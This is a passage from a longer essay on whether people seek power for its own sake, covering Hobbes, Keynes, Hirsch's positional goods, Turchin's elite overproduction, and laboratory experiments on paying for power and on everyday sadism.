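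Researchers decided which passages to count by comparing stories from people whose interest in power had just been aroused with stories from people in a neutral mood. Joseph Veroff used students who had stood for campus office and were waiting for the result. David Winter, a student of McClelland's who published *The Power Motive* in 1973, showed business students a film of President Kennedy's inauguration. The resulting scoring system covers forceful actions such as attacks and threats, attempts to control, persuade or impress people, and help that nobody asked for.

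Winter later adapted the system for speeches and letters, so that he could study leaders who would never sit down to write stories for a psychologist. The score is the number of power images per thousand words:

score = 1,000 × (power images ÷ words)

Winter scored speeches by the number of power images per 1,000 words, so a speech of 2,000 words with 12 power images scores 6. He found that American presidents whose inaugural addresses scored high were more likely to lead the country into war, and that historians tended to rate them as greater presidents. His 1993 study examined the speeches British monarchs had given to open Parliament since the early seventeenth century. War was more likely when the speeches had many images of power and few of friendship, and wars tended to end only after the power images had declined.

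These findings fit the idea that some leaders have a stronger drive for power and that this drive makes them more warlike. But ministers and speechwriters write most of the words in the speeches. A government that already expects a war also has good reason to talk about strength and threats, so the coming war may explain what the speeches say.

Critics have questioned whether the measure is reliable. Trained coders usually agree about how to score a story, but the same person can score high on one picture and low on the next, and people's scores often change a good deal when they retake the test. Winter and Abigail Stewart replied in 1977 that this was partly due to the instructions, because people who think they should be creative avoid writing the same story twice. When Winter and Stewart told people not to worry about whether their new stories resembled the old ones, the scores were much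 more stable.

An unreliable measure usually makes a real relationship look weaker than it is. If the outcome is measured perfectly, the standard correction is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

If the true correlation is 0.5 and the reliability is 0.36, researchers will on average observe a correlation of only 0.3. Low reliability is therefore a poor reason to dismiss Winter's results as a whole. The small number of presidents is a better reason, because a few unusual cases in a small group can produce a correlation by chance.

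Even a perfectly accurate score would not settle whether people want power for itself, because a story about a man who takes over a company may be about control or about the money he will make. The scoring system also counts both a teacher who inspires her pupils and a general who crushes a revolt, though only the general coerces anyone.

### Money-making as an outlet

In the last chapter of his *General Theory* (1936), the economist John Maynard Keynes suggested that the chance to make a fortune can direct the dangerous impulses of people with a strong drive for power into fairly harmless activity. Without it, he wrote, the same impulses might come out as cruelty or a reckless pursuit of personal power. He thought it better for a man to be a tyrant over his bank balance than over his fellow citizens. Brittan, in his preface to Russell, explains that tyranny over money is milder because a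 rich man who wants a goat has to find someone willing to sell one, and cannot force a particular person to hand over a particular animal.

Keynes gave no evidence for this, and it depends on money-making being a substitute for power over people. Making money is often a step towards such power. Russell's rich man bought a legislature, and others have bought newspapers. Keynes admitted that people sometimes seek wealth to gain power, and claimed only that they sometimes seek it instead of power.

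If people want power for itself even some of the time, abundance could increase the competition for it. In a 1930 essay, Keynes predicted that rich countries might solve scarcity within a century, and that people would then regard the love of money as a kind of illness. An ambitious man who now spends eighty hours a week building a supermarket chain would have to find something else to do, which might be politics or chess. Schumpeter thought that art and science could absorb some of the energy that once went into war.

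Keynes also thought that the game of business could be played for much lower stakes once the players got used to them. People might therefore go on competing for money after it had stopped buying anything they needed, just as card players compete for chips. This would work for someone who enjoys winning, but it would do little for someone who wants other people to obey him, since winning chips doesn't give him control over anyone.

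## The view that rank and safety stay scarce when goods are plentiful

Someone might seek power because he fears his neighbours or wants them to look up to him, even if he isn't greedy and doesn't enjoy power for itself. Plenty of food and housing would not necessarily make him safe or respected. On this view, scarcity does make people seek power, but some scarce things, including safety and respect, can't be manufactured.

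Thomas Hobbes gave an early version of the argument in *Leviathan*, which he published in 1651 after nearly a decade of civil war in England. In the chapter *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery*, he names three causes of quarrel: competition, "diffidence" (distrust) and glory. Competition makes people attack for gain, and distrust for safety. Glory makes them attack for reputation, over trifles such as "a word, a smile, a different opinion".

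Abundance would weaken the motive of gain but might not remove it. Nobody needs to steal cattle that are nearly free, but Hobbes says that men who attack for gain also want other men's wives and children. A raider who wants captives to work his fields might accept machines instead, while one who wants wives would not. The motives of safety and reputation don't depend on a shortage of goods.

### Fear as a reason to seek power

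Hobbes begins his argument about distrust by observing that people are roughly equal in strength. Even the weakest can kill the strongest, by plotting in secret or by joining with others, so nobody can rely on his own strength. A man with a good farm can expect others to band together to take it and perhaps kill him. Whoever takes it then faces the same danger. Hobbes concludes that a person's most reasonable protection is "anticipation", which means mastering as many people as possible until nobody is left who could threaten him.

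In this story people attack because the farm is worth taking, and abundance might remove that motive. But Hobbes adds that some people enjoy conquest and carry it further than their safety requires. Others, who would happily live within modest bounds, then have to increase their own power too, because they could not survive for long by only defending themselves. A few people who want power for itself could therefore cause a general struggle for power among people who mostly want to be left alone.

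In an earlier chapter, *Of the Difference of Manners*, Hobbes says that everyone has a "restless desire of power after power", which ends only when they die. He explains that people may be content with a moderate amount of power and still seek more, because they cannot otherwise be sure of keeping what they have. They seek power as a means to safety, although the quotation alone sounds like a love of power for itself.

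The same chapter gives some reason for optimism about abundance. Hobbes thought people who want comfort tend to accept a government, while needy people unhappy with their condition tend to stir up trouble. Abundance should leave fewer people in need. But he also listed men ambitious for military command among the troublemakers, and they would still need a war to win honour.

### The security dilemma

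In 1950 the political scientist John Herz gave the name "security dilemma" to a problem much like the one Hobbes described. When one country arms to protect itself, its neighbours become less safe, so they arm too, and everyone may end up in more danger. This can happen even if no country wants to conquer another.

A simple example shows why each side may also have a reason to attack. Suppose two countries have all the goods they can use, and each values continued peace at 10. A country that strikes first can disarm the other, but the war does some damage and leaves the winner with 8. A country that gets hit first ends up with 0. If p is the chance that the other side will attack, then:

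value of waiting = 10 × (1 − p)

value of striking first = 8

Both countries prefer peace to a successful war, but either will attack if it thinks p, the chance that the other is about to attack, is above 20%. Each country's fear can increase the other's. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the example of a householder who meets a burglar at night when both have guns. The burglar may want to leave quietly, and the householder may want to let him, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

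Abundance doesn't necessarily change this calculation. If it makes peace and victory both ten times as valuable, they are worth 100 and 80, and the threshold is still 20%. Abundance does help if war would destroy it. If peace is now worth 40 but a war would leave the winner with only 8, a country should wait unless it thinks the chance of an attack is above 80%.

Good defences help more reliably. If a country would still have 9 after being attacked, waiting is always worth at least 9, so neither side gains by striking first. Robert Jervis, another political scientist, argued in 1978 that the dilemma is mild when defending is easier than attacking and countries can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. The countries' wealth matters less than whether a surprise attack would succeed, and the same may be true of rivals racing to build advanced AI.

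Hobbes's solution was a common power strong enough to keep everyone in awe. If the police will punish a violent neighbour, people have much less reason to attack him first. Kings have no such power above them, and Hobbes compared them to gladiators who keep their weapons pointed at one another. His solution makes subjects safer from one another, but it puts them at the mercy of the ruler, who may fear them in turn.

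### Goods that growth cannot multiply

The economist Fred Hirsch applied a similar idea to rich and peaceful countries. In *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, a chapter of his book *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), he argued that no amount of economic growth can satisfy people's desires for social distinction, exclusive access and leadership positions. He coined the term "positional goods" for such things.

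Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, points out that Hirsch never clearly defined the term. Tyssedal takes him to mean any scarce good whose supply cannot grow much without a loss of quality. This is broader than the usual meaning, which involves comparison with other people. High rank is positional in both senses. Land by the sea counts in Hirsch's sense because nobody can make much more coastline, even though its owner may simply like swimming and never think about what the neighbours have.

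Shaharit's essay on Hirsch, *If everyone stands on tiptoe, no one sees better* (2016), states the problem in its title. One person in a crowd can get a better view by standing on tiptoe. If everyone does it, they all have sore feet and the same view as before.

As Tyssedal explains, Hirsch thought growing demand for such goods could crowd a pleasant suburb and make it less pleasant, while land in the country would go to the highest bidder. Candidates for leadership jobs would face what Hirsch called a lengthening obstacle course, needing more years of education for jobs that once required fewer. Hirsch thought splitting up the jobs would not help much, because people enjoy sharing leadership less than having it to themselves.

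Suppose that ten people with equal incomes compete to become mayor. In a model of contests that the economist Gordon Tullock proposed, each candidate's chance of winning is her share of the total spending. If n candidates each value the post at V, then none of them can do better by changing her spending when:

spending per candidate = V × (n − 1) ÷ n²

With ten candidates, each spends 9% of V. If everyone earns $50,000 a year and values the post at a year's income, each spends $4,500 for a one in ten chance of winning. If all incomes rise tenfold and the post is still worth a year's income, each spends $45,000 for the same one in ten chance, because there is still only one mayor.

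The result depends on the value of the post rising with income. That is plausible if the candidates want to be mayor for the rank, because the other things they could buy with the money matter less to them as they get richer. But a candidate who only wants the mayor's salary would have less reason to compete once she was comfortable. The example therefore explains how competition for rank could continue when goods are plentiful, but it does not show how many people care about rank.

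Critics thought Hirsch went too far. In *Standing on each other's shoulders?*, Gershuny (1978) took Hirsch's central claim to be that growth only raises the price of scarce positional goods, and called it fallacious. In *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth*, Lee (2016) accepted that not everyone can have a holiday home in the Hamptons or send their children to Harvard, but found Hirsch "needlessly gloomy" about it.

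Evidence on happiness gives the critics some support. If people cared only about rank, making everyone richer would not make them happier on average. Shaharit's essay cites research suggesting that people in Western countries did not become happier on average as they grew richer, but Stevenson and Wolfers found that people in rich countries are more satisfied than people in poor ones. People probably care about both goods and rank, and they might still care about rank when they have all the goods they want.

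### Whether prosperity breeds too many contenders

Peter Turchin, who uses mathematical models to study history, argues that competition for high positions can destabilise a society, a problem he calls "elite overproduction". In *Are we overproducing elites and instability?*, an interview with Grossmann (2023), he compared it to a game of musical chairs in which the organisers add players instead of removing chairs. The losers tend to be ambitious, educated and good at organising, so some of them try to overthrow the system out of disappointment.

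His main modern example is the United States, where he says the number of people with at least $10 million, adjusted for inflation, rose about tenfold between 1980 and the 2010s, and some of them wanted to use their money to win political office. But Congress still had only 435 representatives and 100 senators, as Turchin notes in *Why Is the Cost of Running for Office Exploding?* Between 1990 and 2012, inflation-adjusted spending by winning House candidates more than doubled. As in the mayoral contest, richer candidates were spending more on the same number of posts.

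Turchin also reports that the number of House candidates rose by 54% between 2000 and 2010, but most of that increase came in a single election. The number went from 1,233 in 2000 to only 1,377 in 2008, then jumped to 1,897 in 2010 and fell to 1,711 in 2012. Fewer people ran for the Senate in 2008 than in 2000. A growing class of rich and ambitious people should have produced a steadier rise, so the figures for campaign spending support him better than those for candidates.

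He doesn't think prosperity always has this effect. From the New Deal of the 1930s until the late 1970s, he says, American wages rose along with productivity, and the number of contenders stayed roughly in balance with the number of positions. The trouble began when most of the gains started going to people who were already rich. If he is right, abundance would be more dangerous when most of it goes to a few people.

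The main criticism of Turchin's data is that he changes his definition of an elite. Persuasion's *There Is No Surplus Elite in America* says that he defines the elite by income for the South before the Civil War, and by high office or honour for later periods. It also quotes the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, who complained that Turchin's elite is sometimes the richest 1%, sometimes the richest 10% and sometimes every professional with a degree. A researcher could use such a flexible definition to find too many elites before almost any crisis. The article adds that Turchin's model predicts more unrest in four northern states in the 1850s and 1860s, but his own data on events such as riots peak between about 1825 and 1835 and then fall rapidly.

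In *Why Theory Is Important*, Turchin responds to a related suspicion, that he picked whichever data happened to fit. He says that his theory determined which variables to look at, and that he published its predictions before testing them on the United States. This is a reasonable defence against that charge, but it does not explain why the meaning of "elite" should change from one period to another.

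The definition matters because abundance would solve one version of the problem but not the other. If the frustrated contenders are people who can't earn a decent living, they lack material goods. Persuasion accepts that this kind of frustration can cause unrest, and cites South Korea, where law schools in 1960 produced about eighteen times as many graduates as the profession could absorb. Turchin's work on farming societies may describe the same kind of shortage. As Alexander summarises it in *Book Review*, civil wars continue until so many nobles have died that the survivors see there is more than enough for all of them and begin to cooperate. If the nobles were fighting mainly over land and income, this supports the view that people seek power to get scarce goods.

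Abundance would not help contenders who want high office or fame for the distinction it brings. Persuasion argues that such people have always existed and don't explain America's recent turmoil. A disappointed historian can usually find another well-paid job, and the gap between new history doctorates and academic posts was about as wide in the 1970s as it is now. This seems a fair objection to Turchin's account of the United States. But it mostly concerns aspiring professors and novelists, and people who wanted to run the country may be less willing to accept a substitute.

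Even a large surplus of contenders does not always end in violence. Turchin told Grossmann that perhaps 10 or 15% of the crises he studied had a positive outcome, and Hoyer et al. (2025) describe how structural reforms eased four of them, including one in the early Roman Republic.

### Dominance and prestige

The anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White argued in 2001 that people gain rank in two ways, a distinction psychologists have since used widely. A person has dominance when others give way out of fear, and prestige when others freely defer to him because they admire his skill or knowledge. A gang leader may have only dominance, and a respected surgeon only prestige. Henrich and Gil-White thought that dominance was much older than prestige and that humans shared it with other primates. They suggested that prestige evolved because people learn from one another, and being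 pleasant to a skilled hunter is a good way to get close enough to learn from him.

In 2013 the psychologists Joey Cheng, Jessica Tracy and their colleagues put strangers in small groups to solve a problem together. Members whom the others saw as either dominant or prestigious had more influence over the group's decisions, but people liked only the prestigious ones.

Hobbes had noticed both. He wrote that people hurt those who look down on them to "extort a greater value" from them, which is a bid for dominance. He also wrote that the desire for praise leads people to do praiseworthy things to please those whose judgment they value, and that we care nothing for the praise of people we despise. If so, a tyrant who holds his subjects in contempt can make them cheer but cannot enjoy it much. A ruler who wants real admiration has some reason to leave people free to withhold it.

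This distinction allows a more optimistic view of abundance. A town can have only one best chess player, but someone else can be the best cook, and a third person can run the best choir. Robert Nozick suggested in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people's self-esteem would differ less if they disagreed about which qualities mattered. Tyssedal similarly argues that the fixed supply of a positional good hardly matters when good substitutes are easy to get.

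Some arithmetic shows how far this could go. If a society ranks everyone in only one way, then 1% of people are in the top 1%. Suppose instead that it has 100 separate rankings, and that doing well in one makes a person no more likely to do well in another. The share of people who are in the top 1% of at least one ranking is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The real figure would be lower, since people who do well at one thing often do well at others, and nobody takes up a hundred pursuits. People also respect some pursuits more than others, so winning a Nobel Prize impresses more people than winning a prize for growing marrows. Still, people with plenty of free time could develop many more ways to earn respect, and this might satisfy most of those who now struggle to be first at work.

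Political power is harder to replace with other kinds of status. People who don't care about chess can ignore a chess champion, but they can't ignore a dictator. Someone who wants others to fear him would get little from being admired as a cook. As Hobbes pointed out, even a few people like this can force everyone else to worry about their own safety.

### What each view predicts

The view that rank and safety stay scarce could explain almost any behaviour after the fact, because nearly everyone has a rival or something to fear. To test it, we need cases where people have nobody to impress or fear. If they still pay for power or hurt others, they probably want these things for their own sake. Secure rulers come closest to this outside the laboratory, though they usually have an audience. Hobbes wrote that once kings had made themselves safe, some wanted fame from new conquests, others ease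 and pleasure, and others admiration for their skill in some art.

| Test | Power is a means to scarce goods | People want power or others' suffering for itself | Rank and safety stay scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying to control what happens to powerless people, with no material benefit | Nobody pays, unless by mistake. | Some people pay, even in secret. | People pay if it raises their rank in others' eyes, and rarely in secret. |
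| Hurting others without material gain | People do not do it. | Some people hurt even harmless strangers, and a few enjoy it. | People hurt rivals and those they fear, but leave harmless strangers alone. |
| Behaviour under shortage and plenty | Shortage makes people harsher, and plenty makes them gentler. | The desire remains under plenty, though shortage may add other reasons for harshness. | Plenty makes people gentler only if they also feel safe and respected. |
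| Conduct of rich societies | Conquest and forced labour decline as goods become cheap. | People still try to dominate others wherever they can get away with it. | People still compete for office and countries still arm, but good laws and many routes to prestige reduce violence. |
| Conduct of rulers who are secure and have all the goods they can use | They stop exploiting people, and may neglect them. | They go on controlling people, and some are cruel for pleasure. | They stop attacking people out of fear, but may still demand deference or seek fame. |

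## Whether people pay for power that brings them nothing

In laboratory experiments, economists have offered people power that brings no goods, admiration or safety. They measured willingness to pay, the most money a person would give up to get this power. The sums were small, but a large minority paid.

### The Power Game

In 2018 Pikulina and Tergiman ran an experiment called the Power Game with 288 students at Pennsylvania State University. The students played in anonymous pairs, A and B, and only A made decisions. If A did nothing, each got $12.30. In each of ten rounds, A could instead pay a price of up to $2 to set B's earnings at any amount from $0 to $16.30. In the last round the price was −$0.25, so A got an extra 25 cents for setting B's earnings.

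The students did not know their roles, so they all decided as if they were A. They knew that only one decision, picked at random, would count, and that they would never learn which one. Paying a positive price could only lower A's earnings, yet 64% of the students did so at least once, and 8% paid every price they saw.

These payments could have several motives. A generous student might pay 50 cents so that B gets $16.30 instead of $12.30, and a spiteful one might pay the same to leave B with nothing. Both want power only as a way to change what B receives. Economists call this concern for what other people receive, kind or unkind, a social preference.

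To test whether students were paying for power or because they cared how much B earned, Pikulina and Tergiman gave them another task, which had not been announced in advance. Suppose a student had paid $1 and given B $5, leaving herself with $11.30. She now had to choose between that same result and $12.30 each. Both results had been available before, but she could no longer pick B's earnings from a wide range. If she had paid the first time because she wanted B to get $5, she should give up the dollar again. If she took $12.30 each instead, she must have paid for something else. The researchers conclude that such a student had paid for the power to choose.

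Students who had refused a price also faced a new choice. For example, someone who had refused to pay $1 could now give up $1 to raise B's earnings by $2. This helped identify people who cared about B but disliked having to decide B's earnings.

The students reversed 55% of the choices for which they had paid a positive price. The researchers grouped the 178 students who behaved consistently, meaning that they paid every price up to some limit and none above it. About 48% never paid a positive price in either task, so they seem to have cared only about their own earnings. Another 28% paid for power but would not pay for the same results without it. About 11% paid equally in both tasks, as people do when they care only about the result. Most of the rest had mixed motives or fitted no group.

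Pikulina and Tergiman report that about 36% of students had preferences about power in some form. About 4% disliked having power, which leaves about 32% who liked it. When the researchers included the inconsistent students, for a total of 288, they still put about a quarter in the group that valued power but not its results.

On average, this group would pay $1.08 for power, or about 9% of $12.30. Nearly a third of them would pay 25 cents but not 50. They gave B $9.91 on average, $2.39 less than B would have had if they had done nothing. But they mostly seem not to have cared how much B got, as long as they made the decision, and they did not seem to be trying to hurt B. The same student might give B a lot in one round and little in another, and only 41% gave the same amount in two rounds that left their own earnings identical. If they had paid because they enjoyed B's losses, they should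 have been willing to pay for those losses again in the later task.

### Power over a person

Neither regret nor a late understanding of the rules appears to explain why these students reversed their decisions. When they played the original game again, 82% of those who had valued power but not its results fell into the same group. They were also no more likely than others to say that something about the experiment had confused them.

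Perhaps they just enjoyed having options. In 2019 the researchers changed the game in three ways to find out what people were paying for.

| What paying allows A to do | Consistent participants | Share who value power but not its results | Average price they would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set another person's earnings, from $0 to $16.30 (original game) | 178 | 27.5% | $1.08 |
| Set another person's earnings, from $0 to $12.30 | 48 | 20.8% | $0.60 |
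| Set a charity's payment, from $0 to $16.30 | 50 | 4.0% | $0.25 |
| Have a computer draw another person's earnings at random, from $0 to $16.30 | 47 | 2.1% | $0.75 |

The charity version offers as many options as the original, so a liking for options cannot explain why people paid in the original but hardly anyone paid in the charity version. Pikulina and Tergiman suggest that people value power more when it affects another individual than when it affects an organisation. In the random version, paying still changes what happens to a person, but A doesn't decide how. Participants seem to have wanted to determine someone's earnings, not just change them.

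The last two percentages represent only two people and one person, but chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop from 27.5%. The charity result may also be due to people having firm views about how much a charity should get. They would then pay for that outcome in both tasks and count as having a social preference, even if they also enjoyed the choice.

In the version with a maximum of $12.30, people could not be generous, since B would get $12.30 anyway. About a fifth of people still paid for power and did not care about its results, but they would pay only about half as much. This suggests that people enjoy power partly because it lets them help.

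### Paying to choose between equally good options

Gomez-Martinez and Herz point out that A always has some power in this game, because even in the later task A picks one of two amounts for B. A student who reverses her choice may therefore want more power without caring whether she has some or none. They designed an experiment in which people who didn't pay had no say.

The researchers recruited 1,800 people online in 2023, 300 each from the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Poland, Portugal and Mexico. Each participant chose how to divide points, worth real money, between two strangers. Her own pay was the same whatever she chose. The equal option gave each stranger 2,000 points, and the unequal option gave one stranger 3,000 points and the other x points. The researchers changed x from round to round to find the value at which she had no preference. For example, if she took the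 unequal option when x was 1,600 and the equal option when x was 1,400, they would try values in between.

They then matched her with two new strangers and offered her the two options she had just shown she thought equally good. She could choose between them herself, at a price, or leave the choice to another participant. Since she liked both equally, she had no practical reason to care who chose. Nobody else would know what she had done, so she couldn't impress anyone by paying. Some prices were negative, so people who disliked choosing could pay to avoid it.

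The researchers dropped 286 people for whom they could not find two equally liked options. Of the remaining 1,514, 41.4% would pay to choose, 39.8% would pay nothing either way, and 18.8% would pay to avoid choosing. Counting payments to avoid choosing as negative, participants would pay an average of 2.5% of their 2,000 starting points to choose. Those who wanted to choose would pay 8.2% on average, close to the 9% in the Power Game. The overall average was positive in all six countries, but it was more than three times as high in Mexico as in the United States.

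Errors could make these figures too high. Suppose someone would be indifferent if x were 1,500, but one careless answer leads the researchers to offer her 1,600. She now slightly prefers the unequal option, and may pay to make sure the strangers get it. About two thirds of the participants gave perfectly consistent answers in the first stage, so they are less likely to have made this error. They were willing to pay 2.2% of the starting sum, almost as much as the whole sample.

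People can also make mistakes about the price. Suppose everyone who paid to avoid choosing did so by mistake, and mistakes in the other direction were equally common. About 19% of participants would then have paid to choose by mistake, leaving about 23% who really wanted to. Some people probably dislike deciding how much strangers get, so the true share is likely to be higher. Even 23% is far more than we would expect if people wanted power only for the goods it brings.

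The secrecy of the experiment also makes it hard to argue that people paid to have others see them as higher in rank. They might still have felt superior to the strangers whose points they controlled, and an experiment can't easily prevent that.

Participants had already spent ten rounds dividing points when the researchers asked them to pay to continue. Some may have paid because they disliked giving up a role they already had. If so, the result is better evidence of why people hold on to power than of why they seek it.

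### Who pays

Gomez-Martinez and Herz also asked participants about politics. People who would pay to choose supported rule by the army, or by a strong leader who can ignore parliament and elections, more than others did, and supported democracy less. The two groups did not differ in their opinion of rule by experts. Those who would pay also scored higher on the social dominance orientation questionnaire, which measures how much a person likes hierarchy and wants to dominate groups of lower status.

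People who cared less about equality would pay more for power. The researchers assumed that a participant who gives two strangers x₁ and x₂ points values the result at:

u = x₁ + x₂ − γ|x₁ − x₂|

Here γ measures how much she dislikes inequality. If γ is 0, she cares only about the total, so she is indifferent between 2,000 points each and a split of 3,000 and 1,000. If γ is 1, she accepts the unequal option only when the poorer stranger gets at least 2,000. On average, people whose γ was higher by 1 were willing to pay about 33 points less, which is a large difference compared with the overall average of 50.

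If the same pattern holds outside the laboratory, the people who most want to decide how a society divides its wealth may also care least about dividing it equally. But a correlation between answers that ordinary people gave online is weak evidence about the people who reach high office.

Another experiment, reported in *The Allures of Power* (Gidseg, 2025), did not confirm the link with authoritarian attitudes. Gidseg measured participants' preference for authoritarianism and their personality traits. She reports that the only robust pattern was that people who scored higher on openness or agreeableness tended to spend more on power.

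### Paying to control worthless points

In Gidseg's main game, both players again start with $12.30, but A decides how much power to buy. Each dollar A spends widens the range from which she can pick B's earnings. Suppose a dollar lets A raise or lower B's earnings by up to $3. If A wants to give B an extra $1.50, she needs to spend only 50 cents. If she spends $1 and still gives B $1.50, she has paid 50 cents for options she didn't use.

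Some people bought options that they never used. *Allures of Power Data* (Gidseg, 2026), a later summary of the study, puts their share at 49%. This is good evidence that they were not paying only for the result, although a few may have changed their minds after buying.

Gidseg also ran a version in which A could change only B's points. The points were worth nothing, and the computer displayed them at the end next to each player's earnings. Many participants spent as much to control these points as to control real money.

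She sorted people into four types by how they used their power over real earnings:

- 28% were benevolent, which means that they never lowered B's earnings when they bought power.
- 37% were capricious, and both raised and lowered B's earnings at least once.
- 10% were malevolent, and never raised B's earnings.
- 24% were selfish, and bought power once at most.

Among people who bought power more than once, only about one in eight was malevolent. The capricious group bought the most unused power, and on the whole they left their partners slightly better off. The malevolent group spent as much on power as the capricious group. But those who began with the money game bought much less power in the points game, so they apparently wanted their partners to lose something real. Though few, the malevolent buyers most resemble the people we would worry about most as rulers.

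If people seek power to gain rank, they should pay more for it when others know about it. Gidseg showed some of the passive players, who were strangers to A, an on-screen explanation of exactly what A had decided, and told others only that somebody had influenced their earnings. This made no difference to how much people spent. She later wrote that the results were precise enough to rule out a moderate effect, but that the experiment may have been a poor test of recognition.

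According to the same summary, 86% of participants behaved as if they valued power for itself "by at least one criterion". This is much higher than in the other experiments, partly because participants needed to pass only one of several tests. If three unrelated tests each wrongly picked out 20% of people, about 49% (1 − 0.8³) would pass at least one by mistake. Gidseg accepts that she cannot fully rule out other explanations.

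The points game also makes it less clear why people pay for power. Changing a stranger's worthless points has almost no effect on the stranger. If people will pay as much for this as for control over money, some may just find it more fun to do something than to sit and watch. But if amusement were the whole explanation, more people should have paid to set a charity's payment in Pikulina and Tergiman's experiment.

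### Not wanting to be controlled

Several experiments that seem to show a love of authority could instead reflect a wish for autonomy, meaning control over one's own life. In 2013 Ernst Fehr, Holger Herz and Tom Wilkening reported that people in charge often refused to hand a decision to a subordinate, even when they could expect to earn much more by handing it over. In 2014 David Owens and colleagues found that people bet on their own answers to quiz questions, rather than a partner's, more often than they should have if they only wanted to maximise their winnings. These people gave up money to control their own earnings, even though this gave them no power over anyone else.

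Neri and Rommeswinkel (2014), in *Decision Rights*, tried to measure the possible motives separately. They distinguish power from freedom, which is control over one's own outcome, and from "interference", which is being subject to another person's control. For example, if one of two officemates controls the thermostat, she has freedom because she can set the temperature she likes. She also has power over her colleague, who has to live with her choice and so suffers interference.

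In one experiment, one player bid for the right to make a decision that affected both players. If the bid failed, the other player decided. The researchers varied how much freedom and power the right gave, and how much interference it prevented. They also measured how much each player disliked risk, because a cautious player might bid high just to avoid uncertainty.

Participants bid more for the right than its effect on their earnings could justify, by about 20% of the difference between the best and worst payoffs. A dislike of interference best explained the behaviour of 56 to 77% of participants, depending on the method, and there was only weak evidence that people enjoyed freedom or power. Neri and Rommeswinkel think the same dislike could explain why people in charge refuse to delegate and why people bet on themselves.

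This can't explain the payments in the other experiments, where nobody could interfere with the payer. In the Power Game, A got $12.30 for certain if she didn't pay, and in the experiment by Gomez-Martinez and Herz, the other participant could affect only the strangers' points. So some people wanted power even when their own autonomy was not at risk. Gomez-Martinez and Herz also found that people who said they liked to control events in their own lives would pay somewhat more to choose for strangers, so the desires for autonomy and power may often go together.

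Neri and Rommeswinkel may have found little desire for power because their game offered a rather weak form of power. Chance determined which option would suit each player, and a winning bidder who took the best option for herself might hardly think about how her choice affected the other player. Pikulina and Tergiman suggest that people don't value influence over others when it works only through probabilities, which fits their result with the random draw. Looking for the single motive that best explains each person's bids can also miss a weaker one.

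The experiments are compatible if many people dislike being controlled fairly strongly, while fewer like controlling others, and often only weakly. That would be partly encouraging, because everyone can be free from a boss at the same time, unlike having power over others. Someone who only wants to be left alone might be content with good legal protection, though hating to take orders can still lead him to seek the top job.

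### Paying to please the experimenter

People who come to a laboratory expect to do something, and may pay for power because they think the researchers want them to. Pikulina and Tergiman tried to prevent this by having students who refused to pay type something too. In an earlier version of the game with 292 students, those who refused picked their own earnings instead, so they also had a decision that mattered. A substantial share of students still paid for power.

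An experiment about giving advice shows how hard it is to rule out this explanation. In *Self-competence increases the willingness to pay for social influence* (Hertz, Tyropoulou and colleagues, 2020), participants advised a client on which of two urns contained a coin. The client followed either the participant or a rival adviser, and participants could give up a little of their pay to make the client more likely to pick them next time. In both the online and laboratory versions, almost four in five paid at least once. They were especially likely to pay after giving correct advice that the client had ignored. A computer played both the client and the rival, so nobody gained any real influence.

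The researchers also ran a control experiment, in which paying only raised participants' chance of seeing whether the client had picked them. Most people never paid, which suggests that influence mattered. But the pattern of payments did not differ significantly from those in the first two experiments. With only about 50 people in each group, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

The advice game is also more about persuasion than power. The client can ignore the adviser, and an adviser who wants credit for being right is seeking prestige.

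### Small stakes and similar wealth

In the experiment by Gomez-Martinez and Herz, 1,200 points were worth £1, so participants would pay about 4 pence on average, and even those who wanted to choose would pay only about 14 pence. Many people would pay that much to make a dull half-hour slightly more interesting. Nobody in these experiments risked a career or prison, as people who seize power often do.

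The authors regard their result as a minimum, because they tested only a narrow form of power and removed everything else that might attract people to it. Neri and Rommeswinkel report that Björn Bartling, Fehr and Herz found in 2014 that people valued the right to decide more when more money was at stake, although their experiment could not separate power from autonomy. People also valued that right more when their interests were closer to the other person's, which would be odd if they mainly enjoyed overruling someone.

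The effect of abundance depends on how the taste for power changes with wealth. If people would give up 8% of everything they owned for power, someone with $10 million would spend $800,000 on it. If they would never give up more than a few pence, the taste would have no practical importance. The experiments are consistent with either possibility, because none made some participants much richer than others or made goods scarcer for some.

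The nearest evidence comes from participants' ordinary incomes. Gomez-Martinez and Herz found that willingness to pay fell by about 2 points for each extra £10,000 of income, but the drop was barely distinguishable from chance, and it was even smaller among the most consistent participants. A few pence also matter less to richer people, so they should be willing to pay more for the same pleasure. It is therefore hard to tell from these figures whether richer people want power less.

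The same survey asked whether people can get rich only at the expense of others, or whether wealth can grow until there is enough for everyone. If the wish for power came from a belief that there isn't enough for everyone, people who held that belief should have paid more for power. Gomez-Martinez and Herz found no connection between the belief and how much people paid.

Someone who agrees with Inglehart that values form in childhood could still argue that the participants learned to want power in a world of scarcity. An experimenter could give some participants $12 and others $1,200 to see whether those given more want power less, but this would not show how people who had never known scarcity would behave.

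## Whether people hurt others when they gain nothing

Loving power is different from enjoying other people's pain, so cruelty has to be tested separately. Most of the students who paid for power in Pikulina and Tergiman's experiment seem not to have wanted anyone to suffer, and someone who joins a crowd to watch a beating can enjoy the victim's pain without wanting to rule anyone. The malevolent tenth of Gidseg's participants never raised a partner's earnings, but taking a few dollars from a stranger is a mild way to hurt someone. Psychologists have also tested more serious cruelty by letting people hurt a harmless victim for no gain, then recording who does it and how they feel about it.

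### Killing bugs and blasting strangers

Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013), in *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*, studied people who enjoy cruelty but are neither criminals nor sexual sadists. Their first experiment had usable data from 71 psychology students, who thought it was about coping with difficult jobs. Each student chose between killing bugs, helping the experimenter kill bugs, cleaning dirty toilets and enduring the pain of ice water. Those who chose to kill bugs got a modified coffee grinder and three live pill bugs, in cups labelled Muffin, Ike and Tootsie. They had to drop each bug into the grinder, force down the lid and grind. The machine made a crunching noise, but a hidden barrier kept the bugs away from the blades.

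About 27% of the students chose to kill the bugs, and another 27% chose to help kill them. Those who chose to kill agreed more than other students with statements such as "Hurting people is exciting". A student whose sadism score was one standard deviation higher (a typical distance from the average) had about 2.1 times the odds of choosing to kill. For example, a 25% chance would rise to about 41%. But the estimate is very imprecise, and without adjusting for gender and fear of bugs, the researchers could not rule out chance.

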